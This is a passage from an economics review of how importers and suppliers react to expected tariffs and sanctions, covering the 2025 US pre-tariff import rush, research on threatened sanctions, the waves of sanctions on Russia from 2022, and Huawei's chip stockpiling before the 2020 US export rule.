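Imports of medicines rose by more in March 2025 than total goods imports did, and Bloomberg's *US Trade Deficit Widens to a Record on Pre-Tariff Drug Imports* (2025) called the inflow the largest ever. Many of the medicines came from Ireland, where American drug companies have large factories. Imports from Ireland doubled to $30.7 billion in March, then fell to $10.9 billion in April.

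In these months, the category "finished metal shapes" consisted largely of gold bars. Imports from Switzerland, where refiners cast much of the world's gold, rose by $41 billion in the first quarter. Gold imports were already declining in March. BEA leaves most of this trade out of gross domestic product (GDP), because moving investors' gold between vaults adds nothing to production.

Medicines and metal shapes together account for 62 per cent of April's fall in goods imports. Both are valuable for their size and cost little to store relative to their price, so importing them early is worthwhile even if the chance of a tariff is modest. An estimate of ordinary manufacturers' stockpiling based on the total would have been far too high.

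The rush also distorted growth in the exporting countries. In Taiwan, net exports added 8.6 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter, while falling inventories subtracted 7.1, according to chart data from the Federal Reserve (2025). Taiwan's sellers evidently met much of the extra demand with goods they had already made. In the euro area, de Soyres and colleagues found that net exports added more than 1 point, compared with about 0.1 in a typical quarter of the previous two years.

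### Payback, and the investment boom that hid it

Imports totaled $351 billion in April 2025, far less than in March but close to the total for April 2024. Neither the drop from March nor the small change from a year earlier measures the effect of the tariffs.

The fall was much clearer in trade with China. Tariffs on Chinese goods rose by more than 100 percentage points in April, and imports from China dropped to $25.4 billion, the lowest since March 2020, according to BEA (2025). Imports from Vietnam and Taiwan reached record levels that month.

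Eck and colleagues describe how many firms stopped ordering from China and sold from stock until the US and China negotiated the tariff down. In a model by the economist Junyuan Chen, firms with large inventories respond the same way to a very high but temporary tariff, then place larger orders to restock. A stockpile can therefore save a firm more than the tariff it expected, because the firm can wait out a higher one.

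By October 2025, total monthly imports had fallen to $331.4 billion, according to an official release reprinted in The Pine Tree's *U.S. International Trade Deficit in Goods and Services Shrinks Significantly* (2026). Some of that decline was due to importers having bought early and some was the lasting effect of the tariffs, but monthly totals don't show how much each contributed.

Yet imports rose over 2025 as a whole. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (2026), Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues attribute this to the boom in AI investment and estimate that imports would have fallen by 10 per cent without it. The government had also spared most capital goods, the category that includes computers, from the highest tariffs. Imports in September 2026 were $426.6 billion, more than at the peak of the rush, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and BEA's *Monthly U.S. International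 Trade in Goods and Services, September 2026* (2026).

The early purchases still distorted comparisons a year later. The U.S. Census Bureau and BEA's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026) reports that the trade deficit for January to April 2026 was 49 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025. Higher exports accounted for $128 billion of the $214 billion improvement. The remaining $85 billion or so came from lower imports, compared with months when importers had been rushing goods in.

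### How long early purchases delayed price rises

Early purchases delay price rises because importers can keep selling goods they brought in before the tariff. In Carreras-Valle and Lee's model of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs, prices jump to 1.7 per cent below their eventual level when the tariff starts, then take about a year to rise the rest of the way.

The 2025 stockpiles probably did not last that long. The whole increase in imports in the first quarter of 2025, including gold, equalled about three weeks of imports at the previous year's rate. Purchases in late 2024 would add to that, and some importers held far more than the average. Even so, most shops and factories would have run out of the goods they bought early well before the end of 2025.

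Importers also had less duty to pass on to customers than the announced rates implied. Eck and colleagues calculate that announced tariffs raised the average rate by 12.4 percentage points between 2024 and December 2025, while the rate importers incurred rose by only 6.9 points. The gap was much smaller a year after the 2018 tariffs began, when announced tariffs had raised the average rate by 1.9 points and the incurred rate had risen by 1.5.

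In April 2025, a large part of the difference came from goods at sea. The new tariffs exempted goods already shipped (a savings clause), so cargoes kept arriving at the old rate for several weeks. Importers could also put goods in a bonded warehouse and owe no duty until they took them out. The rest came mainly from importers buying a smaller share of their goods from heavily taxed countries. Some of those importers were using up stock and others had permanently changed suppliers, but Eck and colleagues cannot tell from trade data how many did each.

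### What importers could not bring forward

There was no sign that US importers front-loaded Canadian manufactured goods in the first quarter of 2025, and these imports fell markedly from April. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that a rush depends partly on how closely the two countries' factories work together and on whether buyers have room to store the goods. A car plant that receives parts from across the border as it needs them has little room to store extra parts, and it can't use them until it builds the cars they go into.

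Distance also limits how much importers can stockpile before a tariff. A container ship from Asia takes weeks, so an importer who learns of a tariff only days ahead can hurry goods that are already packed but cannot order new ones in time. The United States imposed tariffs on all Chinese imports in February 2025 and again in March. China's exports to the United States fell from the beginning of that year, while many other countries' exports to it surged.

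In 2025, importers who had run out of time to stockpile could still look for another supplier, though this was harder than in 2018, when the tariff increases applied mostly to Chinese goods. The St. Louis Fed's *The Shifting U.S. Import Landscape* found that purchases of computers and electronics shifted from China to the rest of Asia, Mexico, Canada and the EU. Clothing purchases shifted less, and mainly to other Asian countries. Furniture imports fell from all these places, but most from China.

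## Threatened sanctions in the data, and the case of Russia from 2022

American importers could rush to beat a tariff because their foreign suppliers were willing to sell. Trade sanctions, which governments use to punish or pressure another country, often forbid the seller from delivering. A seller that fears trouble with its own government may stop selling before sanctions require it to. Some economists have found that trade rises when a government threatens sanctions, while others have found that it falls well before sanctions begin.

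### More trade under threat, 1950 to 2009

*The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) used a gravity model to compare threatened sanctions with imposed ones between 1960 and 2009. A gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features of the pair, such as whether they have a trade agreement. Researchers then check whether two countries in a dispute trade more or less with each other than the model predicts.

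Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the two sides, but threats increased it, even for food and medicines. Afesorgbor suggests that trade may have risen because people in both countries stockpiled goods before the sanctions began, though the study did not observe inventories.

In a doctoral dissertation, *Winning the War*, Allen (2019) used a similar model with yearly data for 180 countries from 1950 to 2005. When an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the threatened country were 43 per cent higher, but trade did not clearly change when the threat came from an importing country. This pattern fits stockpiling, since a buyer has most reason to stockpile when it may lose its supplier.

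Other results in the dissertation fit stockpiling less well. Sanctions that exporting countries actually imposed had no clear effect on their sales, so buyers would have had little to gain from stockpiling. When Allen accounts for the threatened country's trade with others, the 43 per cent rise also falls to about 26 per cent and is barely distinguishable from zero.

The rise also seems to last too long for stockpiling alone to explain. Allen's data give the start and end of each dispute but not the dates of individual threats within it, and the average dispute lasted 4.2 years. A country that bought 43 per cent more than usual for that long and stored all of the extra would end up with about 22 months' supply. Stockpiling could explain a few months of higher trade, but a rise lasting years probably has other causes as well.

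### Less trade before sanctions begin

Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade*, also used a gravity model but found that trade fell before sanctions officially began. Bista and Sheridan, in *Economic Sanctions and Export Margins*, studied exports between 1962 and 2019. In the three years before a complete ban on trade, average exports per product were about 20 per cent lower than expected and total exports about 10 per cent lower, though the estimate for total exports is too uncertain to rule out no change. Bista and Sheridan suggest that exporters who expect to lose a market start looking for other customers early.

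These two studies look at the period before governments imposed sanctions, while Afesorgbor and Allen look at threats, many of which were never carried out. Of the 503 disputes in Allen's data that involved a threat, 273 ended without sanctions. In some of these, the governments may have settled their differences, and better relations could have increased trade without any stockpiling. Of the 398 disputes that did lead to sanctions, 168 had little or no threat beforehand.

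The two sets of results can both be right if sellers can tell which threats are serious. Trade could then rise on average under threats but still fall before the sanctions that governments impose.

### Russia's imports and the later waves of sanctions

In 2021 Russia imported about $24 billion of goods a month. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and seven other governments banned many exports to it. The bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value, and imports of the banned goods fell by 55 per cent, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025).

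The governments held some sanctions back so they could add more if the war continued, and they did not say which goods would be next. New bans took effect in 18 different months of 2022 and 2023. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how trade in these goods changed before each ban.

Companies could often guess which products would be sanctioned next. Governments tried to coordinate, but *Trade Sanctions against Russia* (2025) shows that their lists still differed considerably. A Russian importer might lose its American supplier of a product in April 2022 and its European supplier a year later, or not at all. After April 2022, nearly all the trade that came under new sanctions, measured by value, was in products that at least one other country had already banned.

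The researchers added up Russian customs records of individual shipments by month. They divided imports into trade flows, each one narrowly defined product from one country, such as pumps from Japan. They compared flows about to come under sanctions with all the others. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences, because it compares changes over time between groups that a policy affects at different dates.

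As a simplified example of the comparison, suppose the EU will ban exports of pumps to Russia next year. After the invasion, Russia's imports of EU pumps fall from 100 to 36, while its imports of other EU goods fall from 100 to 60. Russia's imports from India, which imposes no sanctions, stay at 100 for most goods but fall to 90 for pumps.

The general decline in trade with the EU would reduce EU pumps to 60, and weaker demand for pumps would reduce them further to 54. The method attributes the remaining one-third fall, from 54 to 36, to the coming ban, because neither of those factors explains it.

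### No change before the first wave, a large fall before later ones

The first wave of sanctions, in March and April 2022, covered 86.6 per cent of sanctioned trade flows and about 79 per cent of their value. Egorov and colleagues found no significant change in these flows, relative to other imports, between January 2021 and the invasion. There is therefore no sign that buyers stockpiled these goods or that suppliers withdrew before the largest set of bans.

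Western governments had threatened sanctions before the invasion, but companies may not have known enough about them to act. Importers may also have doubted that Russia would invade. Russian companies may instead have stockpiled goods of every kind, which would not show up in a comparison between goods. The researchers think this unlikely, because companies could have guessed that advanced products with military uses were at more risk than ordinary consumer goods.

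Imports of goods that came under sanctions after April 2022 fell long before the bans. Between the invasion and the ban, while the trade was still legal, they were on average 34 per cent lower than imports of other goods would suggest. After the ban they were 47 per cent lower. They did not fall to zero, partly because many bans covered only some of the goods in a customs category and governments granted licences for others. Imports of goods banned in 2023 began to fall as soon as the war started, often more than a year before the ban.

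The early fall was larger for the 2023 bans than for the 2022 bans. Companies may have become better at predicting sanctions as they saw more of them. But the later bans may also have covered different kinds of goods, so the difference is weak evidence that companies learned to predict sanctions.

### The cost of bans that never came

If companies were reacting to a threat, they should also have cut trade in goods that seemed likely to be banned next but never were. To look for this, Egorov and colleagues took products that at least one country had banned and examined imports of them from other sanctioning countries that had not banned them by the end of 2023.

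For products that some country first banned in March 2022, these never-sanctioned imports were 34 per cent lower on average. Imports that were later sanctioned were 45 per cent lower while they were still legal. For products first banned in April 2022, the never-sanctioned imports fell clearly for only about three months. For products first banned after that, the average fall was 20 per cent.

The researchers then estimated how much Russia lost between March 2022 and December 2023 because of the escalation after April 2022:

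| Source of the change | Change in imports ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Threatened goods that never came under sanctions | −23.9 |
| Sanctioned goods, after the ban | −11.0 |
| Sanctioned goods, before the ban | −2.7 |
| Sanctioned products bought through friendly countries, after the first ban | −1.4 |
| Sanctioned products bought through friendly countries, before the first ban | −0.3 |
| All effects together | −36.0 |

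The separate figures add up to more than the $36 billion total because the researchers calculated each effect with the others excluded. The total equals about a month and a half of Russia's imports in 2021, and two-thirds of it is in goods that were only under threat. A threat had a smaller effect on each good than a ban did, but the threats covered far more trade than the later bans.

The two-thirds share compares the threat created by all the sanctions with the direct effect of only the later ones. The $24 billion includes goods that came under threat because another country had banned the same product in the first wave, but the $11 billion leaves out the direct effect of that wave, which was by far the largest. The share therefore does not show that the threat of sanctions cost Russia more than sanctions as a whole.

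Some of the $24 billion may also have causes other than the threat. A Japanese machine might contain an American part already under sanctions, which would make it illegal to ship even though Japan had not banned it. Egorov and colleagues attribute the whole loss to uncertainty, but it also includes the effect of the expected ban itself, which research on the votes on China separated from the effect of uncertainty. The method misses any threat that applied equally to all goods, so the true loss from threats could instead be larger.

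### Buying early through third countries

Russian companies may have stockpiled by other routes. The researchers looked at imports from eight places that journalists had identified as common transit points, including China, Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Imports of soon-to-be-sanctioned products from these places rose by an average of 0.26 log points, or about 30 per cent, before any country had banned those products. (The paper gives 23 per cent, which is the conversion for a fall of 0.26 log points.) Most of the increase was in goods made in the sanctioning countries and shipped through the transit points.

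The timing fits a permanent change of route better than stocking up, which is how Egorov and colleagues describe it. If buyers had been stockpiling, imports should have fallen after the ban as they used up their stocks. Instead, imports through friendly countries were even higher after the ban than before it. Companies seem to have set up new supply routes early and kept using them.

The rise is also uncertain. When the researchers estimated all the effects together, to keep affected goods out of the comparison group, most of the increase through friendly countries was no longer statistically significant. The small losses in the table come from those joint estimates.

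Allen found something similar in the older data. A country's imports from its largest suppliers outside the dispute were 42 per cent higher during a threat and 55 per cent higher during imposed sanctions. Both studies suggest that threatened buyers look for other suppliers, though their findings differ on trade with the country making the threat.

### Why a supplier may stop before it has to

Trade figures show only the sales that both sides agreed to. A Russian factory may have wanted a year's supply of bearings in 2022, but if the German maker would not sell them, customs records would show a fall in trade. Sellers rarely refuse such orders ahead of a tariff, because they break no law by delivering and can profit from the rush.

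Many exporters have to spend money before they earn anything from a customer. They adapt a machine, train technicians or give the buyer time to pay. Suppose this costs F and cannot be recovered, that the customer then brings in a profit of m each month, and that there is a probability q each month that a ban ends the business. The seller can expect about 1/q months of sales, so the deal is worthwhile if

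m / q > F

If F is $60,000 and m is $5,000, a 5 per cent monthly chance of a ban leaves an expected 20 months of sales and $100,000 in profit, so the seller goes ahead. At 10 per cent, the seller expects 10 months and $50,000, and turns the customer down. A threat can therefore stop new business long before a ban is certain, even as it makes the buyer want a larger stock.

The formula also suggests that custom machinery should disappear before standard parts, because its makers have much more to lose if a ban comes. A seller of standard parts that takes payment in advance has almost nothing to lose, so F is close to zero and it can keep selling until the last day. Egorov and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the Russian case, that exporters gradually wound down business they expected to lose, though they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

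If the increase through friendly countries is real, it supports this explanation, because it would mean that Russian buyers still wanted the goods after direct sales had fallen. The method also removes the effect of any general drop in Russian demand for a product, since it compares the same product from different countries.

### Which explanation fits the conflicting results

| Study | Period compared with normal trade | Change in trade with the sanctioning country |
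|---|---|---|
| Afesorgbor | During a threat, 1960 to 2009 | Higher |
| Allen | During an exporter's threat, 1950 to 2005 | 43% higher |
| Dai and colleagues | Before imposed sanctions | Lower |
| Bista and Sheridan | Three years before complete sanctions, 1962 to 2019 | About 20% lower per product, no clear change in total |
| Egorov and colleagues | Before the first wave against Russia | No clear change |
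| Egorov and colleagues | Between the invasion and later bans | 34% lower |

The difference between yearly and monthly data explains little of why the studies disagree. Suppose a country imports 100 units a month and doubles its purchases in the two months before a ban. If the ban starts on 1 January, the previous year's imports are 1,400 units instead of 1,200, a rise of 17 per cent. If it starts on 1 July, that year's imports are only 800, a fall of a third despite the rush. Yearly data should therefore tend to hide stockpiling, but Allen's study used yearly data and found higher trade, while Bista and Sheridan's, also yearly, found a fall.

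Some of the early fall in exports to Russia could be due to the war itself rather than to expected sanctions. Russia lost access to much of the international payment system, the EU closed its airspace and banned Russian lorries and ships, and many Western companies left under public pressure. The method allows for these shocks as long as they affected all of a country's exports equally, but they may not have. A German maker of machine tools probably faced more pressure to leave than a German maker of medicines, even before any ban on machine tools.

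The war can't be the whole explanation, though, because studies by Dai and colleagues and by Bista and Sheridan found lower trade before sanctions in data that end before the invasion. Wars and political crises preceded some of those sanctions too, but the cases cover many countries and decades.

Whether a threatened ban has a set date probably matters as well. If it does, the buyer knows how long it has to stockpile and the seller knows how long it can safely deliver. Chip makers had such a date when the United States cut off Huawei in 2020. In the Russian case, companies faced successive waves of sanctions without knowing when their own product would be banned, so a supplier could have a machine half-built or goods in transit when a ban took effect.

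This would explain why imports fell before the later waves but not before the first. By May 2022, unlike in January, exporters had seen that governments would carry out their threats and could tell from other countries' lists which products were at risk. But the better information and the war arrived at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Supplier withdrawal is the most convincing explanation for the fall in Russia's direct imports. The evidence that stockpiling caused the earlier rise under threats is much weaker. Neither Afesorgbor's result nor Allen's shows that a buyer facing a credible export ban will succeed in building a stock, because the seller may refuse to sell.

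### Evidence that would separate buyers from sellers

Prices would help show how buyers and suppliers respond to threatened sanctions. If buyers rush to stock up and suppliers are willing to sell, prices and quantities should both rise. If suppliers withdraw while buyers still want the goods, prices should rise and quantities fall. If buyers lose interest, prices and quantities should both fall. Russian customs records contain the value and weight of each shipment, so researchers could compare the price per kilogram of the same product from threatened and unthreatened countries. They would have to check that the quality of the goods had not changed.

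Company records could test the stockpiling explanation directly. *Trade Sanctions* already links Russian customs data to firms' balance sheets. If companies that relied on threatened goods increased their inventories while imports from the sanctioning countries fell, they must have found the goods elsewhere. Suppliers' order books would be better because they would show the orders they turned down, which never appear in customs data.

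For the older cases, researchers would need to know the month of each threat and whether the government carried it out. If trade peaked just before a ban and then fell lower than it did after similar bans imposed without warning, that would point to stockpiling. But if trade rose just as much in disputes that both sides expected to settle, the rise would point to some other cause. Separating storable goods from perishable ones would also help, as it did in the study of the votes on China.

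### How early withdrawal hides the effect of sanctions

When suppliers withdraw before a restriction takes effect, comparing trade before and after it understates the fall. Stockpiling causes the opposite error in tariff studies. In the later Russian waves, imports were 34 per cent below normal before the bans and 47 per cent below normal after them, a fall from 66 to 53 if normal trade is 100. An analyst who compared only these two periods would conclude that the bans had cut imports by 20 per cent, less than half of the full 47 per cent fall.

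The same problem can affect studies that cover many sanctions. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, estimate that complete trade sanctions reduce trade between the two sides by 58 per cent. Their method corrects for several biases in earlier work, but it assumes that, on average, trade does not change in anticipation of sanctions. If suppliers usually withdraw early, the true reduction is larger than 58 per cent, and if buyers usually stockpile, it is smaller.

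## Huawei's chip purchases, 2018 to 2021

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telephone-network equipment, began stockpiling about two years before the United States cut off most of its chips in September 2020. Its suppliers mostly kept selling for as long as the law allowed, whereas many of Russia's stopped before governments banned their products. Huawei's audited accounts record its stock at the end of each year.

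### From the ZTE ban to the Entity List

In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei that had broken US sanctions on Iran. ZTE had to halt most of its operations until the government lifted the ban that summer. The ban showed Huawei that the US government was willing to cut off a large Chinese telecoms company, and that such a company could not last long without American chips. But Huawei did not know when it might face a ban itself, and ZTE's case suggested that a ban might end in a settlement.

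The risk rose in December 2018, when Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. In January 2019 American prosecutors charged Huawei with fraud and with breaking sanctions on Iran. The accusations resembled those against ZTE, so Huawei had good reason to expect a similar ban, though it still did not know when one might come.

On 16 May 2019, BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List with a presumption of denial for export licences, according to the law firm Skadden's client note *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020). The listing covered only goods from the United States and foreign goods with more than 25 per cent controlled American content. The American firms Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx made many of their chips outside the United States and kept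 selling them to Huawei, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made nearly all the chips Huawei designed for itself, could also keep supplying them.

BIS softened the ban further by issuing, and repeatedly extending, a temporary licence to support Huawei's existing networks and phones. In March 2020 Fortune (2020) reported a fifth reprieve, along with continuing threats to enforce the ban in full. Skadden's note describes rumours in the several months before May that BIS would extend its controls to foreign factories. Huawei could therefore expect to lose TSMC at some point, but did not know when, or whether BIS would give notice.

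### The rule of 15 May 2020 and its grace period

On 15 May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made goods that the seller knows are going to Huawei. From then on, TSMC needed a licence to deliver any Huawei-designed chip made with equipment derived from specified American technology. Advanced factories could hardly avoid such equipment. The three largest American suppliers had more than 40 per cent of the equipment market in 2019, according to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Caught in the Crossfire as US Renews Focus on Huawei* (2020).

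American officials were responding more to Huawei's own chip designs than to its stockpile. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department concluded that the Entity List had failed because Huawei was replacing American chips with its own. Huawei designed these chips with American software, and TSMC made them on American equipment.

Under the rule's 120-day grace period, TSMC could deliver Huawei-designed chips without a licence before 14 September, provided it had begun making them by 15 May. Orders that TSMC had not started work on by then did not qualify, although *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described the exemption as covering orders placed before 15 May. Huawei now knew when deliveries would end, but it was too late to order more chips of its own design.

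Huawei could still buy ready-made chips that other companies had designed, even if TSMC made them. Nine days after the rule, the head of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, told Caixin that Honor would work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. CSIS says this gap in the rule allowed "a massive stockpiling effort". On 17 August, four weeks before the grace period ended, BIS closed the gap by extending the rule to all chips made with American technology, whoever had designed them.

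After mid-September, Huawei could get chips only from its stockpile, Chinese manufacturers and sales licensed by BIS. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei worth up to $61 billion, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. These sales did not necessarily all take place, and the licences were mainly for less advanced chips.

Huawei had about 29 months' warning, counting from the ZTE ban. It had four months' official notice for chips it designed itself and at most four weeks' notice for ready-made chips.

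### The 167.4 billion yuan on Huawei's books

Huawei's accounts divide its inventories by stage of production. The raw materials category includes chips and other parts that Huawei has bought but not yet used, so it is the best available measure of the stockpile. The table uses figures from Huawei's annual reports for 2018 through 2021. The last column divides the value of raw materials by the average monthly cost of the goods Huawei sold that year.

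| End of year | Raw materials (billion yuan) | Finished goods (billion yuan) | All inventories (billion yuan) | Months of cover, raw materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 0.8 |
| 2018 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 96.5 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 167.4 | 1.5 |
| 2020 | 89.2 | 34.4 | 167.7 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 161.3 | 4.4 |

The inventory totals include work in progress, goods on their way to customers and a small amount of contract costs. A change in accounting rules cut the opening figure for 2018 from 72.4 to 66.9 billion yuan. Measured from the revised figure, inventories rose by 44 per cent that year, rather than the 33 per cent calculated from the table.

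Huawei's inventories were worth 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion) at the end of 2019, up 73 per cent in a year. That figure covers everything Huawei held, including unsold phones and goods it had already owned a year earlier. News reports, such as CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU*, often wrongly give it as the amount Huawei spent on stockpiling in 2019.

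Huawei's inventory grew by 70.8 billion yuan in 2019, of which raw materials accounted for only 23.1 billion. Huawei's revenue grew by 19 per cent that year, and if raw materials had grown at the same rate, they would have risen by 6.8 billion yuan. The difference, about 16 billion yuan ($2.3 billion), is a rough estimate of the extra parts Huawei added to its stock in 2019.

Huawei's stock of finished goods rose by 25.9 billion yuan, more than its stock of raw materials did. Some of this increase may have been deliberate, since storing finished equipment also stores the chips inside it. Some may have been phones that Huawei could not sell abroad after it lost access to Google's apps in May 2019.

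Huawei kept stockpiling parts in 2020, although its total inventories rose by only 0.2 per cent. Its stock of raw materials rose by 52 per cent, while its stock of finished goods fell by 34 per cent as it sold its products.

Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020, the value of Huawei's raw materials increased by a factor of 4.7, while its annual revenue grew by about half. If the value of raw materials had grown only as fast as revenue, Huawei would have held about 28 billion yuan of them instead of 89 billion. The difference of 61 billion yuan, or about $9 billion, is a better estimate of the stockpile than the well-known figure of 167.4 billion yuan. It is still rough, because it includes materials other than chips and leaves out chips inside half-finished products.

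The months of cover are also approximate. The stock would have lasted somewhat longer than the table shows, because the cost of goods sold includes wages and other expenses. Cover nearly doubled in 2021 even though the stock barely grew, because Huawei sold far fewer products.

### Cover for each kind of chip

Huawei concentrated its early purchases on a few parts that it could not replace, so its average stock of one and a half months at the end of 2019 does not show how much it held of those parts. Soon after the May 2020 rule, people familiar with the matter told Nikkei Asian Review that Huawei had one and a half to two years' supply of certain American chips, according to CnTechPost's summary of the report.

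These were Intel processors for servers and programmable chips from Xilinx. Buyers can change a programmable chip's function after manufacture, which is useful in base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. According to Caixin, Huawei had developed some ability to make advanced programmable chips but still bought most of them from American companies. Huawei did not disclose how much of its stock these chips made up.

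Nikkei's sources said the buying began at the end of 2018, soon after Meng's arrest, but Huawei's accounts suggest that it began earlier. The value of the raw materials it held rose by 87 per cent during 2018, while revenue grew by less than 20 per cent, and Huawei is unlikely to have bought most of the extra parts in the last few weeks of the year. The ZTE ban is a more likely trigger than Meng's arrest. Higher chip prices and preparations for new 5G equipment may also have raised the value of the stock.

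Huawei designed its own main chip for 5G base stations, the Tiangang, and relied on TSMC to make it. TSMC raised production in late 2019 and shipped more than two million of the chips before the deadline, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in October 2020. The orders were so large that TSMC's executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Huawei told Chinese network operators that it had enough components to supply base stations through 2021 and beyond.

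The number of chips is consistent with that promise. China's operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning more than half of the orders. If Huawei supplied 350,000 stations a year and each needed three Tiangang chips, it would use about a million chips a year, so two million would last two years.

Huawei kept a separate reserve of spare parts. In the 2018 report, its rotating chairman wrote that the company had stored enough to support the equipment already in customers' networks for that equipment's whole working life. A network operator choosing a supplier would care as much about the supply of spare parts as about new base stations.

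Huawei was less well prepared for its next phones. Its newest processor, then known as the Kirin 1020, used TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the most advanced in the world at the time, while the Tiangang used the older 7-nanometre process. TSMC reportedly delivered only part of Huawei's order before the deadline. In June 2020 analysts told Caixin that Huawei's stock of custom chips should last until about the end of the year.

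### How factory capacity limited the last rush

Huawei had cash and TSMC was willing to supply it, but TSMC could make only a limited number of chips in the time left. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make. TSMC could not quickly add production lines, since a new factory takes years to build, and the one it was then planning in Arizona would cost about $12 billion. Apple and other customers also needed the existing lines. Even so, Huawei accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of TSMC's business in 2019, partly because of urgent orders, according to Counterpoint Research.

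As with the supplier in the earlier example, TSMC's output limited how fast Huawei could add to its stock. If a factory can make c chips a month for a customer that uses u, and it begins extra production T months before the cut-off, the customer's extra stock is

(c − u) × T

A new chip is harder to stockpile because there is little time to make it before the cut-off, and output is low while the factory is still learning to make it. Suppose production of a new phone processor begins two months before the cut-off, at half a million a month. The customer will have at most 1 million processors by the cut-off, even if it ordered 10 million and paid in full. If the phone needs 1 million a month once it goes on sale, that is one month's supply.

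The grace period does not change this result if it covers only chips already in production. In the four months after 15 May, TSMC could finish chips it had already started for Huawei, but it needed a licence to start new ones and deliver them. The amount Huawei received by September therefore depended mainly on how many chips TSMC had started by mid-May. TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips in volume since 2018. Production of 5-nanometre chips began only in 2020, and Caixin reported in June that mass production was not due until the end of the year.

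Huawei could instead have started sooner and stockpiled more of its older 7-nanometre phone processors. But rivals would soon sell phones with faster chips, so the stockpile would have lost value with each new model.

### Setser's search for the stockpile in trade data

If Huawei was buying far more foreign chips than usual in 2018, China's imports should have been higher than expected. In *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the economist Brad Setser looked for this effect. One analyst he cites put Huawei's share of world chip demand at 8 to 9 per cent before any stockpiling, so a large increase in its purchases might be visible in national statistics.

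Setser observed that since 2004 China's imports of manufactured goods had tended to grow more slowly than its exports, because Chinese firms were making more of their own components. In recent years, its imports of electronic parts from Asian suppliers had also grown more slowly than its electronics exports. In 2017 and 2018 both kinds of imports were somewhat stronger than this pattern would predict, which is consistent with Chinese firms stockpiling chips.

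But chip prices also rose in those years, which would raise the value of imports even if the number of chips stayed the same. Setser noted that a proper test would correct the trade figures for chip prices, and he thought the data made the stockpile more plausible but didn't prove it. The timing also weakens the case for stockpiling, because imports were already unusually strong in 2017, before the ZTE ban gave Huawei its clearest reason to stockpile.

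Huawei's accounts show that its stock of raw materials rose by 16.4 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) in 2018. Even if the whole increase was imported and none of it came from normal growth, stockpiling would have made only a small difference to a trade surplus of hundreds of billions of dollars.

According to press reports cited by Setser, Huawei had stockpiled between three months' and a year's worth of chips in late 2018. He put its baseline chip purchases at around $20 billion a year, but Huawei's accounts show that all its raw materials at the end of 2018 were worth only about $5 billion. It could therefore have held a year's supply of a few critical chips, but not of all the chips it used.

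### Base stations lasted while phone sales collapsed

Huawei's accounts show that revenue from its carrier business, which sells equipment to network operators, fell by 7 per cent in 2021, the first full year after the cut-off. Consumer revenue, mainly from phones, fell by half.

| Business | Revenue in 2019 (billion yuan) | Revenue in 2020 (billion yuan) | Revenue in 2021 (billion yuan) | Change, 2020 to 2021 |
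|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier networks | 302.0 | 302.6 | 281.5 | −7% |
| Enterprise | 81.6 | 100.3 | 102.4 | +2% |
| Consumer | 467.3 | 482.9 | 243.4 | −50% |
| Whole company | 858.8 | 891.4 | 636.8 | −29% |

The number of chips needed explains much of the difference. Huawei reported in a press release that it shipped 240 million phones in 2019, or about 20 million a month (Huawei, 2020). The two million Tiangang chips might keep base stations in production for two years, but the same number of phone processors would have lasted about three days.

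Base stations also stay on sale for longer than phones. A network operator can install a two-year-old design if it works well, whereas phone buyers compare each model with the latest from Apple or Samsung. Gartner analyst Sheng Linghai told Caixin that stockpiling made sense for base stations because operators replace them less often than people replace phones.

According to TechCentral, the base stations did suffer from shortages of secondary components, which Huawei replaced with less advanced Chinese ones. The substitutes could make the equipment use more power, and Huawei promised to pay part of the operators' extra electricity costs. It could keep these customers by compensating them because they were three large state-owned operators rather than millions of phone buyers.

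Huawei's phone sales fell partly because it lacked chips and partly because its new phones lacked Google's apps. Google had withdrawn the apps after the Entity List decision of May 2019, and no stock of processors could replace them. In the last quarter of 2020, Huawei's phone shipments outside China were 41 per cent lower than a year earlier (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*).

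The sale of Honor also exaggerates the fall in consumer revenue. Huawei agreed to sell the brand in 2020 and transferred it in 2021, after which Honor phones no longer counted in Huawei's sales. In 2021 Huawei also sold xFusion, which made servers with Intel processors. Both sales reduced the number of chips Huawei used each month, which made its stockpile last longer. CSIS says the sales let Huawei save its chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones. Under a new owner, Honor could also try to buy chips in its own name.

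### What the stock cost

Huawei's cash flow from operations fell 61.5 per cent, from 91.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.2 billion in 2020. Barrett blames the rush to buy chips. Huawei gives other reasons, including a fall in what it owed suppliers and spending on research and cloud computing.

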